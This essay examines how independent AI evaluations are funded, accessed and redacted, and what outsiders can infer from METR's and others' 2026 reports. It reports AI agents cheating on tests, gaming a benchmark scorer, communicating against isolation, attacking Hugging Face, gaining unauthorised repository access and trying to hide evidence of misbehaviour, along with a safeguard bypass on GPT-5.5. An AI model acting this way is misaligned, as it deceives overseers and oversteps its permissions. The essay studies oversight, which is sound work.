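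None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that a tie changed a verdict, although he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". Elsewhere he says his point is about structure and public perception, not what particular people did. His evidence supports this more modest claim. It is good reason to want stricter rules and some reason to trust the evaluations less, but it doesn't show how much less.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. A developer can enforce such a rule more easily than an evaluator can, because the developer decides whom it hires.

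### Access by invitation or by law

The October and November agreements rest on promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as part of its commitment there to "independent assessments of our safety controls". thezvi finds this plausible, but thinks the accord requires much less than Altman had promised earlier that month. An accord that companies carry out by choosing their own assessors leaves the most important part of the problem unsolved.

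The European Union has gone further, at least on access. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, whereas its Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI sets out only general expectations about "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. The Commission has drafted detailed rules on what it can demand. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that commented on the draft in April, reports that the rules cover a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The institute welcomes this as a way to detect risks that ordinary outside testing can't reveal, and to avoid long legal battles over access.

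If those rules work as drafted, an evaluator acting for the Commission wouldn't need to stay on good terms with a developer to see its next model. Of the arrangements described here, only this one directly addresses Bak-Coleman's objection about future access. Some dependence would remain, because the Commission needs people who understand the systems, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to.

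### Proposals for auditing

METR made its own proposal in October, a day before Anthropic's announcement. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out how developers could work with METR on three questions: whether training hides evidence of worse misbehaviour, whether a developer's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ideally, it would also have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. This ties access to the question being studied, which is easier to defend than access to everything. For example, an evaluator studying whether agents can evade monitoring needs the monitoring code, but probably not the company's sales figures.

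Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues at 27 other institutions, including Apollo, make a broader proposal in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Drawing on other fields, such as food safety, they set out eight principles for AI audits, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. They found that independent auditors can currently use only the public version of a system in most cases, and rarely see its training data, code or documentation.

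They also define four levels of assurance, which run from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. According to a summary by the security consultancy RockCyber, they recommend that every leading developer meet the first level now and that the most advanced aim for the second soon, and they judge that the third and fourth aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

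The levels show how much an audit assumes about the developer's honesty. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to the first level than the fourth. Both teams depend on OpenAI to show them the right records, and neither could easily tell if the company had left some out.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a separate fund pay the auditors. Their model is Germany's TÜV, the inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler testing. If the fund also chose the evaluator, a firm like Faculty could stop worrying about its next contract. The fund would do less for METR, whose money already comes from sources other than the developers. METR would gain more from a rule that developers can't reject a qualified evaluator because of what it previously published.

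## What may an outsider justifiably believe after such an evaluation?

Most of these proposals haven't been adopted, so for now an outsider has to form beliefs from the evaluations that developers allow. METR staff carried out three important ones in 2026, one with a colleague from another organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute carried out a fourth. How much an outsider can justifiably believe from each one depends on what the evaluators claimed, which answer the developer would have liked, what the evaluators could see, and who decided what became public.

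### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated on the tasks. In one, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It also slipped code into its early submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

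METR's result depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and each way of scoring has some merit. If we want to know what Sol can do within the rules, cheating should count as failure, although Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. If we want to know what it can achieve by any means, cheating should perhaps count as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids the choice but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR also had to decide what counted as cheating, and any cheating it missed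 would have counted as success even under its standard method.

OpenAI's interest didn't clearly favour a high or a low figure. A long time horizon appeals to customers, but a very long one might suggest that Sol could automate AI research, which could make it a Critical risk under OpenAI's rules. The company would probably have preferred a figure that was impressive but not alarming, and 11.3 hours fits that best. But METR got this figure from its standard method and published the other two beside it, so it is hard to argue that METR chose the scoring to please OpenAI.

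METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached the Critical level. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So an outsider who believes the conclusion is relying partly on OpenAI's own figures, even though an outside evaluator reached it.

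The trend is also weak evidence about an unusual model, and evaluators most need to catch models that are far ahead of it. METR also called an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a low-risk step along the trend, but for that model it had a usable measurement of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For Sol, it had to rely much more on the trend.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. Outsiders may justifiably believe that Sol cheats a lot on tests like these and that nobody has measured its time horizon well. They also have some reason to believe that Sol couldn't automate AI research, but this requires trusting METR's judgement and OpenAI's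 scores.

### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

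OpenAI was testing the agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to find ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

These findings embarrassed OpenAI, which could have redacted any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. An outsider therefore has good reason to believe that the attack happened roughly as they describe. If OpenAI influenced the report, it presumably did so to make the attack look less serious.

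The investigators took no payment. OpenAI invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. But they couldn't run the main model involved or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI could in principle have held back the worst transcripts.

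To check whether OpenAI had withheld transcripts, the evaluators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts they had for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had withheld many important transcripts, the check would probably have revealed it, unless OpenAI had also removed the matching messages.

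The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

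OpenAI asked the investigators to add one of the seven questions, whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They found that it had. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way, and an impossible task encourages an agent to look for ways to cheat. This answer suits OpenAI because it makes the attack look partly like the result of a badly designed test. The answer is probably correct, but a company that helps choose the questions can affect what readers conclude even if every answer is accurate.

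The investigators' reliance on AI is a more serious limitation. Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of Sol.

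OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Outsiders can't tell whether these edits made the report fairer or just more favourable to OpenAI. They may justifiably believe that the attack happened and was roughly as large as the report says. They should be less sure about the agents' motives, because the investigators relied more on Sol's summaries there, and they have learned little about whether OpenAI could prevent another attack.

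The investigation also weakens a reason METR gave in June for being reassured. OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, as OpenAI later disclosed. On 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation, agents found a way to get administrator access to an internal software repository. If OpenAI didn't yet know about these events, METR was too optimistic about OpenAI's monitoring.

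### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

The third evaluation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI in research.

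METR's staff had much more time and information than in the other two investigations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on the evaluation and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic showed them a lot of material, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

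The public saw much less of this evidence. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and people who worry about the speed of AI progress should share it. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) observes that the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

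The main evidence left in the public version is an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on this index at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. All of these figures are above 1, so an outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster than before. An outsider has weaker grounds for believing that the pace has doubled, because the case for that rests partly on the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

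Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them quickly and because one person's productivity can rise without the whole company speeding up as much.

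### Was the finding against Anthropic's interest?

METR's finding was awkward for Anthropic in some ways. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower progress, and the company had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

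However, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it planned to do so later in November, in what could be the largest share offering ever. Many investors would be glad that the company had made two years' progress in one, though others might fear the news would lead to regulation. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which doesn't suggest that the company found them very unwelcome.

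So METR's finding shouldn't get the extra weight of an admission against interest. The earlier calculations showed that this extra weight can disappear when the reader doesn't know which answer the interested party wanted.

METR's record is a better reason to believe it. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was small and badly framed. In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) along with the main assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration,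 so they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

The job talks between Anthropic and one of the evaluators, which Bak-Coleman criticised, are a reason for some caution, because one person could have a lot of influence on such a small team. But it is unclear which answer Anthropic wanted, so it is hard to say which way the prospect of a job would have biased that person.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), an article for the law and security website Just Security, Evelyn Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. METR's findings, published two weeks later, support only a partial yes. METR told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, and Anthropic did not stop METR from saying so. But METR couldn't show most of its best evidence or require the company to do anything. thezvi suggests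 that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic judge that evidence.

### The UK institute and an untested repair

When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, it found a way round the model's safeguards. This finding was against OpenAI's interest, and the institute doesn't depend on OpenAI for money. The institute has good reason to keep such methods secret, so outsiders may not be able to repeat the test. But OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, which amounts to admitting it existed. An outsider is therefore well justified in believing that the safeguards on the tested version could fail.

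An outsider has much weaker grounds for believing that the repair worked. The claim that the problem was gone came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. OpenAI may have been right, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so its independence doesn't make the claim more credible.

Even a successful test of the repair wouldn't have shown that the model was safe, because blocking one way around the safeguards can leave others open. An evaluator would have to look for those separately.

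### Showing that a system can do something and showing that it is safe

An evaluator can establish that a system has a capability by demonstrating it once, for example by having the system break into a test server. It doesn't matter much who paid the evaluator as long as others can confirm what happened. No single demonstration can establish that a system is safe, because a safety claim means that nothing sufficiently bad will happen. The strength of that claim depends on how hard the evaluator looked for problems.

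Suppose an evaluator tries 400 prompts and none produces dangerous instructions. With 95% confidence, she can rule out a success rate above about 0.75% for prompts of the same kind. But at that rate, someone who tried 1,000 prompts would get about seven sets of dangerous instructions. She also learns little about prompts of a kind she didn't think of, and a determined attacker may think of some.

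Conflicts of interest matter more for claims that a system is safe than for claims that it is capable. An evaluator who wants to find nothing can test the system lightly and still write a report that is entirely true. Exaggerating a capability is harder if she has to demonstrate it. A company that wants to impress customers might still stage a demonstration, so it matters whether outsiders can repeat it.

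A result from one setting may also not hold in another. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings where evaluators tested the model. This limits claims of safety more than claims of capability. A system that failed to break into one server may succeed with another, while one that succeeded has already shown the ability.

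AI agents are especially hard to judge safe because they can meet so many situations. In fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who heads the auditing firm BABL AI, explains that an outside auditor may have to test small components one at a time and then conclude from the combined results that the whole is "probably safe to use". That conclusion can be wrong even if every test was sound. METR and Redwood's investigators think a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably couldn't have done some of what the Hugging Face agents did together. Testing those agents separately would therefore have missed some of the danger.

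A clean result can be ambiguous. METR wrote in June that it might become more worried about future models if they misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It had seen Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. If METR is right, ordinary tests will become weaker evidence of safety as models get better at recognising them.

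Some claims don't fit into just one of these categories. The claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is an estimate, which METR could not demonstrate. No one can demonstrate why 700 agents joined an attack, even with records of what they did. For such claims, as for claims of safety, an outsider has to ask how much the conclusion depended on the evaluators' judgement.

### Why several evaluators may add little

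Someone who reads the reports on Sol, Hugging Face and Anthropic mostly has one source rather than three, because METR or its staff produced them all. The Hugging Face report carries the names of two organisations, but Wijk and colleagues explain that Greenblatt was working under contract with METR. Even the UK institute isn't wholly separate, since it is one of METR's donors.

The evaluators' staff and funders overlap more widely. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. He adds that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. People from this network might all take those risks too seriously or pay too little attention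 to other harms, though neither mistake would necessarily favour developers.

The methods evaluators share could matter more than the friends they share. Evaluators who use the same test questions or other tools have the same blind spots. If they all have Sol read their transcripts, its tendency to adopt an agent's point of view could affect every report. They may also have the same limits on access. If a developer lets all the evaluators test a model but shows none of them the developer's internal incident reports, they will all miss a danger that appears only in those reports.

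Shared errors can have a large effect. Suppose each evaluator misses 20% of dangerous systems. In the first column of figures, their errors are independent. In the second, half of each evaluator's misses come from a weakness they all share, so they all miss the same 10% of dangerous systems.

| Number of evaluators | All miss the danger, errors unconnected | All miss the danger, half of each one's misses shared |
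|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When evaluators share a weakness of this size, a second evaluator is quite useful, but a third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing. Finding one evaluator who works differently would be better. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator who started from Hugging Face's own server records could have added more than another team reading OpenAI's transcripts.

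If evaluators published their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants, readers could better judge whether the evaluators think independently. But experts who share a blind spot will miss the same problems, so a lack of published disagreement isn't good evidence that no problems exist.

### Is access more important than independence?

One possible objection to this focus on independence is that a fully independent outsider with no access knows very little. METR's work at Anthropic supports this objection. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hadn't changed. That argument fails once unreleased models are included, and METR could include them only because Anthropic shared their scores. The Hugging Face investigators also substantially revised their findings after OpenAI gave them more data during later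 visits.

Developers' own staff have the most access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessors can bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective. It says outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it.

But more access doesn't make an organisation tell the public more. Anthropic had all of METR's figures and others besides, yet it said in its public report that AI hadn't doubled the speed of its research, while admitting in its private report that a doubling was plausible. METR read the private report and chose to give the public a more informative account than Anthropic had.

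Access mainly improves what the evaluator knows, while independence helps determine whether outsiders can learn it from her. Neither can make up for a complete lack of the other.

Access can also reduce independence if the developer decides who gets it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, although people usually worry that evaluators will leak a developer's secrets. Without that privacy, readers may find it hard to trust the evaluators' independence or results. For instance, a developer that can see an evaluator's test questions could train its next model to answer them.

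Access to staff depends on how safe staff feel. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says he believes he lost his job because of how he communicated with outside evaluators. He also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account.

In METR's case, better access and fewer redactions would probably help outsiders more than further rules about funding, but the reverse may be true for an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees for its income.

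Evaluators could press developers to disclose more by giving worse ratings to those that withhold information. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide may do better by refusing access and letting evaluators guess. But if a rating includes a penalty for secrecy, readers can't tell from it how dangerous the evaluator thinks the system is, and the developer's staff, who know more, may dismiss it as uninformed. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing their best estimate of the danger and, separately, a list of what the developer refused to show them.
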